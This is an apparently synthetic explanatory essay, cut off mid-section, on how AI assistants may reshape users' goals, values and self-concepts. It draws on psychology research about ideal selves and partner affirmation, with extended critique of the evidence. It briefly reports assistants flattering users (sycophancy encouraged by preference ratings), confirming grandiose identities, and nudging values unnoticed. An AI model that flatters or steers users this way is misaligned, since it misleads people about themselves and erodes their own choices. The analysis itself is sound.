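# How AI assistants change their users' goals and self-concepts

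## What does it mean to change someone's goals or self-concept?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. People use them to write code and essays, and to talk about their jobs, their relationships and what sort of person they are. Researchers have begun to ask whether those conversations change what people want and how they see themselves.

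Suppose a payroll clerk in her early thirties asks an assistant in January whether she should leave her permanent job and train as a nurse. The assistant sets out some advantages and drawbacks and asks what draws her to nursing. She returns to the subject for months, including after a bad day at the office, after visiting her father in hospital, and as the application deadline gets close. By spring she talks about it quite differently, and several things could have changed.

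### Beliefs, values, goals and the self

An assistant may change only a user's beliefs about her options. Perhaps she had assumed that nursing schools turn away people over thirty, and learned that they don't. She will then choose differently even though she wants exactly what she wanted before. People usually go to an adviser for this kind of change, and it is mostly unobjectionable if the information is right.

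Or her value priorities may have changed. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) describes values as broad, desirable goals that apply across situations and that people rank against one another. The clerk's decision touches at least four of the ten he lists: security (safety and stability, her own included), achievement (success that other people recognise as competence), benevolence (the welfare of people she deals with often) and self-direction (choosing for herself). People differ in how they rank these values, and the ranking matters when the values compete. Schwartz's example is going to church, which may serve tradition and security while sacrificing pleasure and novelty. Leaving a permanent job for a hospital ward gives up some security for the sake of benevolence. If the clerk comes to accept that trade-off generally, in how she spends her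 savings and whom she makes time for, her priorities have shifted. The career choice alone wouldn't establish this. Schwartz warns against inferring basic priorities from a specific opinion, because several values may lie behind it.

A goal is narrower. It is a particular outcome that someone means to bring about, such as starting a nursing degree next September. The clerk could adopt that goal without changing her values if she concluded that nursing serves them better than payroll does.

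Her self-concept is what she believes about her own traits, abilities, roles and values. In January she described herself as squeamish and awkward with strangers. By spring she says she is calm in a crisis, though she hasn't faced one in that time. Such beliefs affect which goals a person adopts. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, cite earlier research in which people who saw themselves as highly extraverted were more likely to set career goals centered on contact with others.

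One remark from an assistant can affect any of these, and what could go wrong differs in each case. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions using the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might leave them with the false belief that the land is degraded scrub. Or they might have the facts right but come under pressure, without noticing, to accept that economic need overrides the environment. Or they might have the facts right and keep their own values, but let the assistant draft a public comment that fails to express their position.

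That scheme covers beliefs about reality, value judgements and actions. It has no separate category for what people believe about themselves, although the paper does report assistants confirming users' grandiose identities. A separate category is useful in the clerk's case because, after months of hearing that she is a born carer, she could have a mistaken idea of herself even if her beliefs about nursing were accurate and her values had not changed.

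### The selves a person might be

The clerk has ideas about who she is and who she might be. *Self-Discrepancy* (Higgins, 1987) sorts these into an actual self (the person someone believes they are), an ideal self (the person they want to become) and an ought self (the person they believe they have a duty to be).

Higgins also distinguishes whose view each one is. People have their own ideals, as well as beliefs about what a parent, a spouse or a close friend would like them to be. The clerk's own ideal is to be a nurse. She thinks that her mother would like her to be a finance director, and that her husband believes she ought to keep the salary while they have a mortgage. She could be wrong about both of them and still be influenced by what she thinks they want. In Higgins's theory, people try to bring the actual self into line with the standards that matter most to them, which differ from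 person to person. People tend to feel disappointed and sad when they fall short of an ideal, and afraid and tense when they fall short of a duty.

Saying that someone has "grown" is therefore incomplete without saying which standard they have grown toward. The gap between the actual and the ideal self can also shrink through a change in either one. The clerk might become more like the nurse she has in mind, or she might replace that ideal with one she already meets. Because the actual self is a belief, the gap can also shrink if she comes to think better of herself without doing anything new.

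Hazel Markus and Paula Nurius introduced the related idea of "possible selves" in 1986. *Possible Selves and Delinquency* (Oyserman and Markus, 1990) defines these as people's ideas of what they could become, would like to become, or are afraid of becoming. A goal becomes a possible self when people picture themselves having reached it. "Start a degree in September" is only a goal, whereas the clerk's picture of herself on a night shift, knowing what to do, is a possible self. Her picture of herself at sixty, still reconciling payslips, is another.

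The selves people fear becoming seem to matter too. Oyserman and Markus interviewed 238 Detroit teenagers, ranging from pupils in ordinary public schools to boys in the state's institution of last resort for young offenders. The groups hoped for much the same things but differed in what they expected and feared. The public school pupils were much more likely than the most delinquent group to pair an expected self with a feared one in the same part of life, such as expecting to have a job and fearing unemployment. A standard measure of self-esteem did not predict how delinquent a teenager was. The interviews recorded these selves at only one moment, so a history of arrests could have shaped the selves as easily as the selves could have led to the arrests. Still, the findings are a reason for caution about any study that measures only whether users feel better about themselves after talking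 to an assistant, because someone can feel better without having a workable idea of their future.

Oyserman and Markus count possible selves as part of the self-concept, while Higgins mostly uses the term for the actual self. The narrower use is more helpful in the clerk's case because it lets us distinguish a change in who she thinks she is from a change in who she wants to be.

### Passing and lasting change

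On the evening after the hospital visit, the clerk would probably rate caring for others as more important than she did the week before, but that needn't mean she has changed. Higgins distinguishes which ideas a person has in memory from how easily each one comes to mind. A recent event can make an idea more accessible for a while. Some ideas are chronically accessible, and these differ from person to person.

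Beliefs about oneself can also shift temporarily. *The Moral Self-Image Scale* describes a "working self-concept", a person's appraisal of themselves at the moment, which changes with events. In its example, a devout man who has spent his life helping poor children has a spat with another driver, while a self-absorbed banker has a similar argument and then makes a small donation. The devout man may then feel less moral than the banker, though neither person's character has changed.

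Value priorities, by contrast, usually change slowly. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two long German surveys. One followed peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, from an average age of 28, and the other drew on a representative sample of the population over 26 years, from an average age of 21. Values kept changing until about age 40, but more slowly than in youth. Concern for others and the wider world became more important, as did the group of values that includes security and tradition, while achievement and power became less important.

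If a single conversation with an assistant seems to rearrange a person's priorities, it probably just brought some values to mind, and only a later measurement could tell. Over a longer period, priorities also change for other reasons. A clerk in her early thirties, for example, is at an age when priorities are drifting anyway, partly toward care for others. A researcher who followed her for some years and credited the assistant with the whole change would overestimate its effect. The researcher would need to compare her with similar people who never had the conversations.

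Values can also shift faster. *An exploratory analysis of changes in work values among nurses*, citing earlier research, reports that about 7% of people undergo a significant shift in values, and it names becoming a parent as one trigger. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a model by the psychologists Bardi and Goodwin in which values can change through effort or automatically, starting when something in the surroundings brings a value to mind. In that model, a temporary change can lead to a lasting one.

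Possible selves seem easier to change than values. *Possible Selves Theory* (Lee and Oyserman, 2023) describes a school programme that met twice a week for six weeks. Pupils connected the adults they hoped to become with steps they could take now, and planned for difficulties. Attendance, test scores and time spent on homework improved, and effects persisted through two years of follow-up. Oyserman was involved in the studies behind this account, and the programme did far more than help pupils picture an attractive future. Lee and Oyserman say that imagining a future self doesn't produce sustained effort without concrete strategies. Still, the programme took only twelve sessions, and a user could easily have that many conversations with an AI assistant.

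A temporary change can also have permanent results. If she hands in her notice on the night of the hospital visit, she will still have resigned after the mood fades. Sharma and colleagues argue that such effects compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs, or on values that are not really theirs, end up in circumstances shaped by the distortion and make their next decisions from there. This seems plausible, but they have not measured it.

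### What an assistant brings to the conversation

To build an assistant, developers first train a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, on an enormous amount of writing. Then they adjust its behaviour. In the approach that Sharma and colleagues describe as common, developers collect people's judgements about which answers they prefer, train a second model (a "preference model") to predict those judgements, and use its scores to reward the assistant during further training. Developers now often add training text generated from a set of written principles, which some companies call a constitution.

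Most of the ratings record only what someone liked at the time. A rater reading one encouraging answer to the clerk can't know whether the clerk will be glad of it three years later, when she may be halfway through her training or back in payroll. Ratings can also encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

Training also leaves a model with a recognisable manner. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, in its default settings, a personality questionnaire to measure the traits it displays. People disagree about whether a program really has a personality, but the paper's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because the style people perceive in a conversation is what influences them. The clerk's best friend has a manner too, but it reaches only a few dozen people, while everyone who uses the same model without altering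 its settings meets roughly the same manner.

However, many assistants can store details from earlier conversations and supply them to the model later, so the clerk need not explain her father's illness again. Users can also personalise an assistant by asking for a particular tone, and some services offer chatbots with invented characters. By April, the clerk may be talking to a system that draws on a record of what she said in January. The assistant could use that record to remind her of the aims she started with. The record could also be a summary written by the model that overstates what she said, for example by changing "sometimes wonders about nursing" to "wants to be a nurse".

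### How many people do this

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Outside work, the largest category of messages is "asking", which OpenAI defines as seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions, whether at work, at school or in personal life. The clerk's first question fits this definition.

Personal use has grown as a share of consumer ChatGPT use. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025, based on OpenAI's data from 100,000 conversations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and personal use remained in line with past trends in the first quarter of 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really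 use ChatGPT for* reports OpenAI's estimate that personal use made up about 70% of consumer use in 2025. All these figures exclude employer-provided accounts, so they overstate the personal share of ChatGPT use as a whole.

"Personal" is a broad category that includes requests for recipes. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that the 2025 study behind that estimate found that 1.9% of conversations concerned relationships, feelings and personal reflection. OpenAI's researchers called this use "fairly small". The figure probably undercounts conversations that touch on people's aims, since a question about retraining as a nurse could easily be classed as "practical guidance", along with tutoring and how-to advice. The true share lies somewhere between 1.9% and 70%, which is a wide range, but even 1.9% is a great many conversations.

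### Whose aims?

Suppose the clerk enrols. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and the self, asks whether people in her position have chosen a future for themselves or are pursuing one that an AI system made persuasive. Since 1999, psychologists have studied a similar question in couples: whether a partner brings out the self a person wants to be or the one the partner would prefer. For users of assistants, the question is which changes they would recognise as progress toward their own aims, and how anyone could know. The clerk's own answer should count for a good deal, but by spring the conversations may have changed the person giving it.

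## How do close partners move each other toward or away from their ideal selves?

In the Michelangelo phenomenon, a close partner's view of a person and behaviour toward them gradually move that person toward or away from their ideal self. *Close partner as sculptor of the ideal self* (Drigotas, Rusbult and colleagues, 1999) introduced the name, which refers to Michelangelo's description of sculpting as chipping away the stone that hides a figure already asleep inside it. The figure represents the person's ideal self, and the sculptor represents the partner.

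### From affirmation to well-being

The process starts with perceptual affirmation, which means seeing someone in a way that fits the person they want to be. The payroll clerk's husband, for example, might think she stays calm around illness, which fits her wish to be a nurse. He needn't have formed that view deliberately. Rusbult, Finkel and Kumashiro (2009), in *The Michelangelo Phenomenon*, point out that a partner who shares someone's goals or values may automatically have faith in that person.

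Next comes behavioural affirmation, in which the partner acts in ways that bring out the behaviour the person is aiming for. When the clerk's father is in hospital, her husband might let her question the doctors and tell her afterwards how well she handled it. He might also cook for a month so that she can study. Some affirmation is so slight that neither partner notices it. In an example from Rusbult and colleagues, a man steers the conversation at a dinner party so that his partner, who would like to be more sociable, ends up telling one of her best stories.

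This should lead to movement toward the ideal self, meaning that the gap between the actual and the ideal self shrinks over time. After talking with doctors several times, the clerk finds it easier, and she starts to believe that she is good in a crisis. The last step is well-being. Rusbult and colleagues treat growth as a basic human motive, so people who are getting closer to their ideals should be more satisfied with their lives and should value the relationship that helped them.

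Disaffirmation moves people away from their ideal selves. A partner can disaffirm someone by being indifferent to their hopes, disapproving of those hopes or getting in the way. The clerk's husband might joke to friends that she can't stand the sight of blood, or take over whenever a doctor comes into the room. She then gets less practice, goes on thinking of herself as squeamish and drifts further from being the nurse she wants to be. He can do all this without ill will. He also disaffirms her if he encourages qualities that don't matter to her, or if he brings out his own ideal in her, which is called Pygmalion influence.

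### Why close partners should matter most

The theory builds on research into interdependence, the way people's outcomes depend on what others do. People adjust their behaviour to those they deal with, and most adjustments end with the encounter. Close partners repeat the same adjustments for years, and Rusbult and colleagues argue that repetition turns the adjustments into stable parts of the self.

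Couples also influence each other more when they share more parts of life. The clerk's husband sees her with her parents, over the household bills and at the end of a bad week, so he can draw out the same quality in many settings. Each of them also has reasons to care how the other turns out. A colleague who thinks she would make a good nurse has less influence on her, because he sees her in only one role and she can easily ignore him.

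On this account, friends, relatives and colleagues can also affirm people, but less powerfully. Nearly all the studies that follow are about romantic partners, so they don't show how much weaker a more distant person's influence would be.

### The first studies

In four studies using several kinds of participants and methods, Drigotas and colleagues found that people who perceived more affirmation from their partners also reported more movement toward their ideal selves. Perceived affirmation, especially behavioural affirmation, was also associated with better-functioning and more stable relationships.

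Later researchers have kept using the questionnaires from this work. On the perceptual scale, people report whether their partner regards them as "the sort of person I would most like to become". On the behavioural scale, they report, among other things, whether their partner acts in ways that let them be their best self. Both scales therefore measure how affirmed someone feels.

One of the four studies recruited pairs of friends. One friend in each pair described how affirming their dating partner was and how well their own goals were going, and the other answered the same questions about the first friend's relationship and progress. When the second friend described the partner as highly affirming, the first friend reported more movement toward their ideal self. This makes it less likely that the link comes only from cheerful people answering everything cheerfully, but it doesn't rule that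 out, since much of what a friend knows about a relationship comes from the person in it.

### Couples talking about their ideals

The most detailed evidence comes from Rusbult, Kumashiro and colleagues (2009), in *The Part of Me That You Bring Out*. For their first study, they recruited 187 couples around Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had recently moved in together, become engaged or married, or who were about to do so. Participants were 26 on average.

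Each person listed the six most important parts of their ideal self. Answers included finishing a master's degree, directing a documentary, exercising more and being less selfish. People then rated whether they had moved closer to or further from each one, on a scale from -4 (further away) to +4 (closer), with 0 meaning no change. They also rated how affirming their partner was.

The couples then had two six-minute conversations on camera in a laboratory, one about an ideal held by each partner. Afterwards, the partners watched the recordings in separate rooms and rated what each of them had done in every two-minute segment. Two trained coders rated the same segments using a 28-item scheme that included whether the partner encouraged the speaker and showed understanding.

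In all three sets of ratings, more affirmation was associated with more movement. The coefficient was .26 for the questionnaires, so people one standard deviation above average on affirmation were about a quarter of a standard deviation above average on movement. It was .57 for the participants' ratings of the conversations and .60 for the coders', but these ratings measured something much smaller than a change in the self. Participants judged whether they had moved closer to a goal during a six-minute talk, and coders judged whether the speaker seemed motivated by the end of it.

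A year later, 137 couples from the same project filled in new questionnaires and kept a diary for eight days, and 191 of their friends sent in reports. The coefficients were .37 for the questionnaires, .47 for the diaries and .48 for the friends.

In this second study, the researchers also examined what affirming partners do. Of the six possibilities they measured, three independently predicted movement: believing in the person's potential, being skilled at helping, and challenging the person to become their ideal self. Affirmation evidently involves more than warmth. In the first study, general supportiveness did not predict movement once the researchers took affirmation into account, although it did predict how well the couple got on.

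When Rusbult and colleagues pooled their first three studies, the coefficient from partner affirmation to movement toward the ideal self was .44, and the coefficient from that movement to couple well-being was .35. Affirmation was also directly linked to couple well-being, with a coefficient of .32. People seem to appreciate a partner who supports their ideals even when they aren't getting closer to those ideals.

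### Partners who already have what someone wants

The main purpose of the 2009 paper was to explain why some partners affirm more than others. Its explanation was ideal similarity, the degree to which a partner already has the qualities a person wants for themselves. The clerk's husband would be high in ideal similarity if he were an unflappable paramedic, but closer to her actual self if he were a careful bookkeeper who disliked hospitals.

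A partner who is a paramedic could tell her which steps come first, and he would probably approve of the plan. She could also copy him. Earlier research had found that comparing yourself with someone who is better at the thing you most want to be good at can be threatening. Rusbult and colleagues expected the threat to be smaller between close partners, who tend to share in each other's successes.

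In the second study, the researchers measured ideal similarity indirectly. Participants rated their partner on 26 attributes, such as "artistic" or "politically active". Later in the session, they picked the five attributes that best described their actual self and the five that best described their ideal self. The ideal similarity score was the partner's average rating on the five ideal attributes. People with higher scores reported more affirmation (.28) and more movement (.25). Many partners resembled both selves, but the links remained when the researchers held similarity to the actual self constant (.21 and .18).

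They ran an experiment to separate the two kinds of similarity properly, with 160 people, nearly all students in Amsterdam. Participants listened to a five-minute recording that asked them to imagine meeting someone at a party. The recording was randomly assigned, and it told them that this person was or wasn't much like them, and was or wasn't the kind of person they hoped to become. They then rated, from 0 to 8, how much the person would help them move toward their ideal self.

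| The imagined person | Like the participant | Unlike the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Has the qualities the participant wants | 5.58 | 5.06 |
| Lacks them | 4.29 | 2.99 |

Participants were randomly assigned to hear different descriptions, so the descriptions caused the difference in ratings. But the ratings are predictions about an imaginary stranger. They show that people expect someone who resembles their ideal self to bring out the best in them. The experiment did not test whether such partners actually do, and it did not vary affirmation.

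Across all the studies, the pooled coefficient from ideal similarity to affirmation was .23, so other factors explain most of the difference in how affirming partners are.

### Older couples and less admirable ideals

Early research on the phenomenon relied heavily on young Americans, who may be unusually interested in personal growth. In *Does Michelangelo Care About Age?*, Bühler, Weidmann and colleagues (2018) surveyed 505 Swiss adults aged 18 to 90 who were in relationships. Older people felt somewhat less affirmed by their partners but reported about as much movement toward their ideal selves as younger people did. At every age, this movement was associated with satisfaction.

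Movement correlated with affirmation more weakly than in the American couples, at .13 for perceptual affirmation and .22 for behavioural affirmation. The two affirmation scales correlated with each other at about .75, so it is doubtful that people can tell these first two steps of the process apart in their own relationships.

In a second analysis from the same Swiss project, *A dyadic personality perspective on the Michelangelo phenomenon*, Bühler, Finkenauer and Grob (2020) followed 163 couples over four years and found that neither kind of affirmation significantly predicted movement toward the ideal self. The estimate for behavioural affirmation was .16, with a margin of error from just below zero to .37. This range includes both no effect and the modest effect found in the larger Swiss sample, so the result fails to confirm the link but isn't evidence against it. The researchers suggest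 that averaging over several ideals may have hidden changes in opposite directions, as when someone becomes more dutiful but less compassionate.

The study's results on personality are harder to reconcile with the idea of sculpting. Extraverted people reported more affirmation and more movement toward their ideal selves, and people prone to worry reported less movement. The partner's personality predicted neither. If partners shape each other, we would expect a partner's agreeableness or anxiety to matter. The study had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a small effect of this kind, so it may have missed one. Still, the pattern suggests that reports of affirmation depend a good deal on the person giving them.

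Gloor, Kumashiro and Morf (*Sculpting Narcissus*, 2025) studied people whose ideals are less obviously worth encouraging. They surveyed three samples of 107, 212 and 213 couples. In two of the samples, people high in grandiose narcissism, who are self-important and eager for admiration, were generally less committed to their relationships. But those who saw their partner as helping them toward their ideal self were about as committed as anyone else. Five of the nine tests of this pattern were statistically significant and three fell just short. People high in vulnerable narcissism, who are insecure and easily wounded, did not show this pattern.

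The study measured commitment, so it provides little evidence about growth. It does illustrate that affirmation, in this model, is defined by the person's own ideal, whatever that ideal is. A husband who helps his wife feel superior to everyone she meets is affirming her if that is who she wants to be.

### Who is doing the rating

Most of the figures above come from people who rated both their partner's affirmation and their own movement toward their ideal self, so anything that biases both ratings will make them agree more closely. For example, someone who is happy with their marriage may rate both their partner and their own progress generously. Rusbult and colleagues collected enough different reports to show how much this bias matters.

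| Who rated affirmation | Who rated movement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The person (questionnaires) | The same person | .26 and .37 |
| The person (filmed conversation) | The same person | .57 |
| The person (eight-day diary) | The same person | .47 |
| Trained coders | The same coders | .60 |
| A friend | The same friend | .48 |
| The partner | The person | .20 and .19 |

In the last row, the partner's report of their own behaviour predicts the other person's report of that other person's progress. Each of the row's two figures averages the questionnaire result with the result from either the conversations or the diaries. The matching averages are about .42 when one person supplied both ratings, so the association is roughly half as strong when two people do the rating.

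Some of that loss may be misleading, because partners can affirm each other without noticing, and the person being affirmed may be the better judge. Yet people's questionnaire answers about affirmation correlated at only .16 with their friends' answers and .11 with the coders' ratings. The coders had seen just one conversation about one goal, so close agreement was unlikely, but .11 is still very low. Affirmation and movement do seem to be related, but the true correlation is probably nearer to .2 than to the pooled .44.

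The wording of the questions adds to the problem. After the filmed conversations, participants rated whether their partner had "helped me move closer to my goal" and whether they had moved closer to it. Agreeing with the first statement implies agreeing with the second. The Swiss questionnaires asked how far people had moved as a result of being in the relationship, so the measure of the outcome already includes the partner's influence.

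The movement scale also can't show whether a partner changed someone's ideals, because participants name their current ideals and then look back at how far they have moved toward them. Suppose the clerk's husband spends two years talking her out of nursing and into management. If she now lists "become a finance manager" as her ideal, she can truthfully report that he affirms it and that she has moved a great deal toward it. Researchers would have needed to record her ideals before he started to detect the change.

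There are also fewer independent samples than papers. Two of the four studies in the 2009 paper used the Chapel Hill couples, as did half of another. Gloor and colleagues drew their first sample from the same project. The samples in the two Swiss papers overlap too.

### What following couples over time shows about cause

If affirmation causes movement, it should come first. Rusbult and colleagues tested this in their fourth study. They measured 103 of the Chapel Hill couples twice, six months apart. They also had 69 first-year students in dating relationships answer short questionnaires every two weeks for six months.

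People's earlier reports of affirmation predicted their later movement, with earlier movement held constant. The coefficients were .14 for the couples and .11 for the students. Both are small, but they are evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that people who are already doing well just describe their partners kindly. Ideal similarity also predicted later movement, at about .2 in the couples and .08 in the students, though the student result fell just short of significance.

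Other explanations are possible. A lasting trait such as extraversion could raise ratings of both affirmation and movement on every occasion, and controlling for earlier movement removes only part of the trait's influence because the measure is imperfect. An event such as a promotion could also raise both ratings, since it might put both partners in a better mood and bring one of them closer to an ideal. Movement could also increase affirmation, because it is easier to believe in someone who is visibly succeeding. The paper reports no test of that direction, though Drigotas and colleagues had allowed for a cycle in which each increases the other.

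The later steps of the process got less support. Movement did not significantly predict later couple well-being in either group (.02 and .05). The researchers also could not test the whole chain over time, from ideal similarity through affirmation to movement, because people's answers changed too little over six months. In the four-year Swiss study of couples, Bühler and colleagues measured affirmation and movement only at the end, so the study can't show which came first.

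The study with the best design is one that Rusbult and colleagues describe in their 2009 review. Researchers filmed married couples discussing a goal related to each person's ideal self, and trained coders rated how affirming each partner was. Four months later, people with more affirming partners were more likely to say they had achieved the goal. The design is better because different people rated the affirmation and the outcome, the affirmation came first, and achieving a goal is more concrete than feeling closer to an ideal. But the review cites an unpublished manuscript for this result and doesn't give the number of couples or the size of the effect.

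Even a full report of that study would leave doubt about whether a partner's affirmation helps people reach their goals. A husband will find it easier to encourage his wife's plan to take a nursing course if she already has the grades to get in, and she would then be likely to succeed with or without him. Researchers could settle the question by coaching a random half of partners to be more affirming and comparing how many people in each half reached their goals, but none of these studies did so.

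## How does affirming someone's ideals differ from flattering, confirming or remaking them?

In their 2009 review, Rusbult and colleagues distinguish affirmation from three other things that fond partners do, which they call enhancement, verification and Pygmalion influence. The clerk's husband would be enhancing if he told her she is wonderful at everything, and verifying if he agreed with her that she is squeamish. He would be exerting Pygmalion influence if he urged her to be more ambitious because that is how he would like to be himself. Each can feel like support, and a partner can do any of them while also affirming.

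### Enhancement

Enhancement means seeing and treating someone more favourably than they see themselves. For example, a clerk might think her cooking is passable, while her husband tells guests it is the best in town.

Couples seem to benefit from this. Murray, Holmes and Griffin (1996), in *The Benefits of Positive Illusions*, asked dating and married couples to rate themselves, each other, a typical partner and an ideal partner. People's impressions of their partners reflected their own self-images and ideals more than their partners' self-descriptions. Rusbult and colleagues cite the study as evidence that relationships work better when partners think more highly of each other than they do of themselves. But a happier relationship isn't the same as growth, since the clerk could enjoy compliments on her cooking for twenty years without getting any closer to nursing.

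Suppose her husband insists instead that she would be good in an emergency, although she doubts it. His view of her is still rosier than her own, but she wants this quality, so he is affirming her too. Rusbult and colleagues argue that enhancement helps most when it concerns a quality the person wants. They don't say how far a partner can safely exaggerate. If he convinces her that she is already unshakeable, she loses a reason to practise, yet her answers to a questionnaire would show movement toward her ideal self.

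### Verification

Verification means seeing and treating someone as they already see themselves. If the clerk calls herself squeamish and her husband agrees, he is verifying her. According to research that Rusbult and colleagues review, couples do better when partners verify each other. This is true even of people with low self-esteem, whose partners verify them by agreeing with their poor opinion of themselves.

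Verification can be compatible with treating someone as the person they want to become. Her husband can agree that she goes pale at the sight of a needle and also believe that she will get used to needles. Rusbult and colleagues report that affirmation and verification made separate contributions when they studied both together. However, they cite an unpublished manuscript that, judging by its title, describes experiments on attraction to potential dates, which are weak evidence about years of marriage.

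A partner can also verify and enhance at the same time. Say the clerk gives herself 3 out of 10 for calmness, 5 for patience and 7 for accuracy, and her husband gives her 4, 6 and 8. He rates her higher than she rates herself on every quality, but he agrees with her about her relative strengths and weaknesses.

### Why affirmation needs an accurate view

Rusbult and colleagues explain the value of verification by going back to the sculptor, who has to know the block of stone as well as the figure inside it. A husband who believes in the clerk but hasn't noticed that she faints at the sight of blood might push her to start in an emergency department. If he had noticed, he might suggest volunteering on a quieter ward first.

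On their account, a skilled partner knows what the person is like and how they see themselves, including where they are mistaken. The clerk, for example, says she is awkward with strangers, but her manager always sends new staff to her because she puts them at ease. Strict verification would mean agreeing with her, whereas an affirming husband would know she believes this and remind her of the new staff. Affirmation therefore needs accuracy, which sometimes means contradicting the person. Contradiction alone may not achieve much, though. *I Think, Therefore I Change* (2025) links changes in self-concept after conflicting feedback to people's reflection on that feedback.

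Some indirect evidence suggests that knowing what someone is actually like helps a partner affirm their ideals. Rusbult and colleagues found that people whose partners resembled their actual selves felt more affirmed, even with the partners' similarity to their ideal selves held constant (.17). These partners also seemed somewhat better at suggesting ways to pursue a goal. The researchers think that such a partner provides a "reality check". But they measured resemblance, and a husband can resemble his wife without knowing her well.

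### Pygmalion influence

In the myth, Pygmalion carves a statue of the woman he wants, and it comes to life. Rusbult and colleagues use the name more narrowly, for a partner who treats someone in ways that fit the partner's own ideal self, regardless of the other person's ideal. The clerk's husband, for example, wishes he himself were more ambitious, so he keeps telling her to apply for promotion.

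This definition concerns the self a husband wants to be, which may differ from the wife he wants to have. If he dreams of being bold but prefers a cautious wife, encouraging her caution wouldn't count. The term is more useful if it covers both cases, because in both he puts his wishes in place of hers.

The review reports, without giving figures, that Pygmalion influence is associated with lower well-being for both the person and the couple. Low well-being could instead be the cause, because people who are unhappy with their marriage may start trying to improve their spouse.

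Pygmalion influence and affirmation overlap when two people share an ideal. If the clerk and her husband both admire calmness, the same encouragement from him brings out both his ideal and hers. Nobody could tell from his behaviour alone which ideal he was following unless the two diverged, for example if she had settled on nursing and he still thought she should go into management.

### Separating affirmation from pleasantness

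One study from the early work on the phenomenon tested whether affirmation adds anything to ordinary niceness. As Rusbult and colleagues describe it, participants rated 25 attributes, such as warm or cold and talkative or reserved, in three ways:

- how desirable the attribute was for people of their age and sex
- how far it belonged to their own ideal self
- how far their partner's thoughts and actions promoted it.

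The researchers then calculated two correlations for each participant. One compared what the partner promoted with what was generally desirable, and the other compared it with the participant's ideal. The second correlation measured affirmation.

An invented example with five attributes rated from 1 to 5 shows how this works. The clerk's husband is good company and doesn't push any of the attributes very hard. The column for his own ideal is not part of the original method, and he would have to fill it in himself.

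| Attribute | Generally desirable | Her ideal | His own ideal | What he promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm in a crisis | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Frank | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheerful | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Well dressed | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Ambitious | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

She wants to be frank because nurses sometimes have to challenge doctors, although she thinks people don't much like frankness in a woman her age.

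The formula for the correlation between two columns, x and y, is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the columns' averages. Every column here contains the numbers 1 to 5 once, so each average is 3 and the bottom of the fraction is always 10. To compare her ideal with what he promotes, we subtract 3 from every rating and multiply the pairs. Going down the table, this gives 2, −2, −2, 2 and 0. The total is 0, so the correlation is 0. For general desirability, the products are 1, 4, 4, 0 and 0, which add up to 9, so the correlation is .9. For his own ideal, they add up to −1, which gives −.1.

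By this measure he is very pleasant and not at all affirming. He encourages her to be calm, which is what she most wants to be, but he also encourages cheerfulness, which matters little to her, and discourages her frankness. The next table compares him with two other possible husbands.

| What he promotes | Correlation with her ideal | With general desirability | With his own ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
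| The ratings above | 0 | .9 | −.1 |
| The same, but with frankness at 5 and cheerfulness at 1 | .8 | −.7 | −.5 |
| Exactly what he wants for himself | −.7 | −.2 | 1 |

Changing two ratings turns the pleasant husband into an affirming one. The change has such a large effect only because there are five attributes; with 25, it would be much smaller.

When the researchers in the real study considered affirmation and general positivity together, affirmation predicted both movement toward the ideal self and couple well-being, while general positivity did not significantly predict either. This supports the idea that encouragement works best when it matches what someone wants to become. General positivity may still have an effect, since a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance.

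This method has an advantage over asking people how affirmed they feel. Someone who rates their partner two points higher on everything doesn't raise either correlation, because only the differences between attributes count. But the method can't detect uniform flattery. If a partner promotes all the attributes equally, the correlation is undefined because its denominator is zero. Anyone using the method to study an assistant would need to measure separately how much the assistant praises overall.

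Correlations of this kind can also be noisy. Rusbult and colleagues scored a partner's similarity to the actual and ideal selves in two ways. Scores based on the five attributes people picked as most characteristic produced significant or nearly significant results in 94% of analyses, compared with 61% for correlations across all the attributes. The researchers suspected that people have no clear opinion about attributes they rate in the middle of the scale.

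### Gaining and losing parts of the self

The Michelangelo research is about whether someone gets closer to an ideal. Emery, Gardner and colleagues (2017) describe the other main approach to partners and self-change as self-expansion, in which people add new content to their self-concept. *You make me a better/worse person* (Mattingly, Lewandowski and McIntyre, 2014) extended this approach with a model in which people can also lose content, and the content gained or lost can be positive or negative.

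| | The clerk gains it | The clerk loses it |
|---|---|---|
| A positive quality | Expansion: she learns to stay calm with patients | Contraction: she stops seeing herself as funny |
| A negative quality | Adulteration: she becomes short-tempered | Pruning: she stops putting off difficult phone calls |

Expanding someone's self-concept differs from affirming their ideals. If a woman's husband teaches her to sail, her self-concept has expanded, but sailing may have nothing to do with who she wants to be.

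Mattingly and colleagues found that people who reported expansion and pruning also reported more love and better relationships. In one of their studies, contraction and adulteration predicted infidelity. Dincer, Eksi and Aron (2018), in *Two new scales in the field of couples and marriage counseling*, surveyed 348 people in relationships in Turkey. Satisfaction correlated at .42 with expansion, .25 with pruning and −.45 with contraction, but its correlation with adulteration (−.11) was not significant. People who reported more pruning also tended to report slightly more adulteration (.20), so a relationship may rid someone of some faults while giving them others.

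*Implications of Relationship-Induced Self-Concept Change Across Partners* (McIntyre, Mattingly and colleagues, 2020) analysed both members of couples. All four kinds of self-concept change were related to the satisfaction or commitment of the person who changed, but only contraction and adulteration were related to the other partner's satisfaction.

### Who decides what counts as positive

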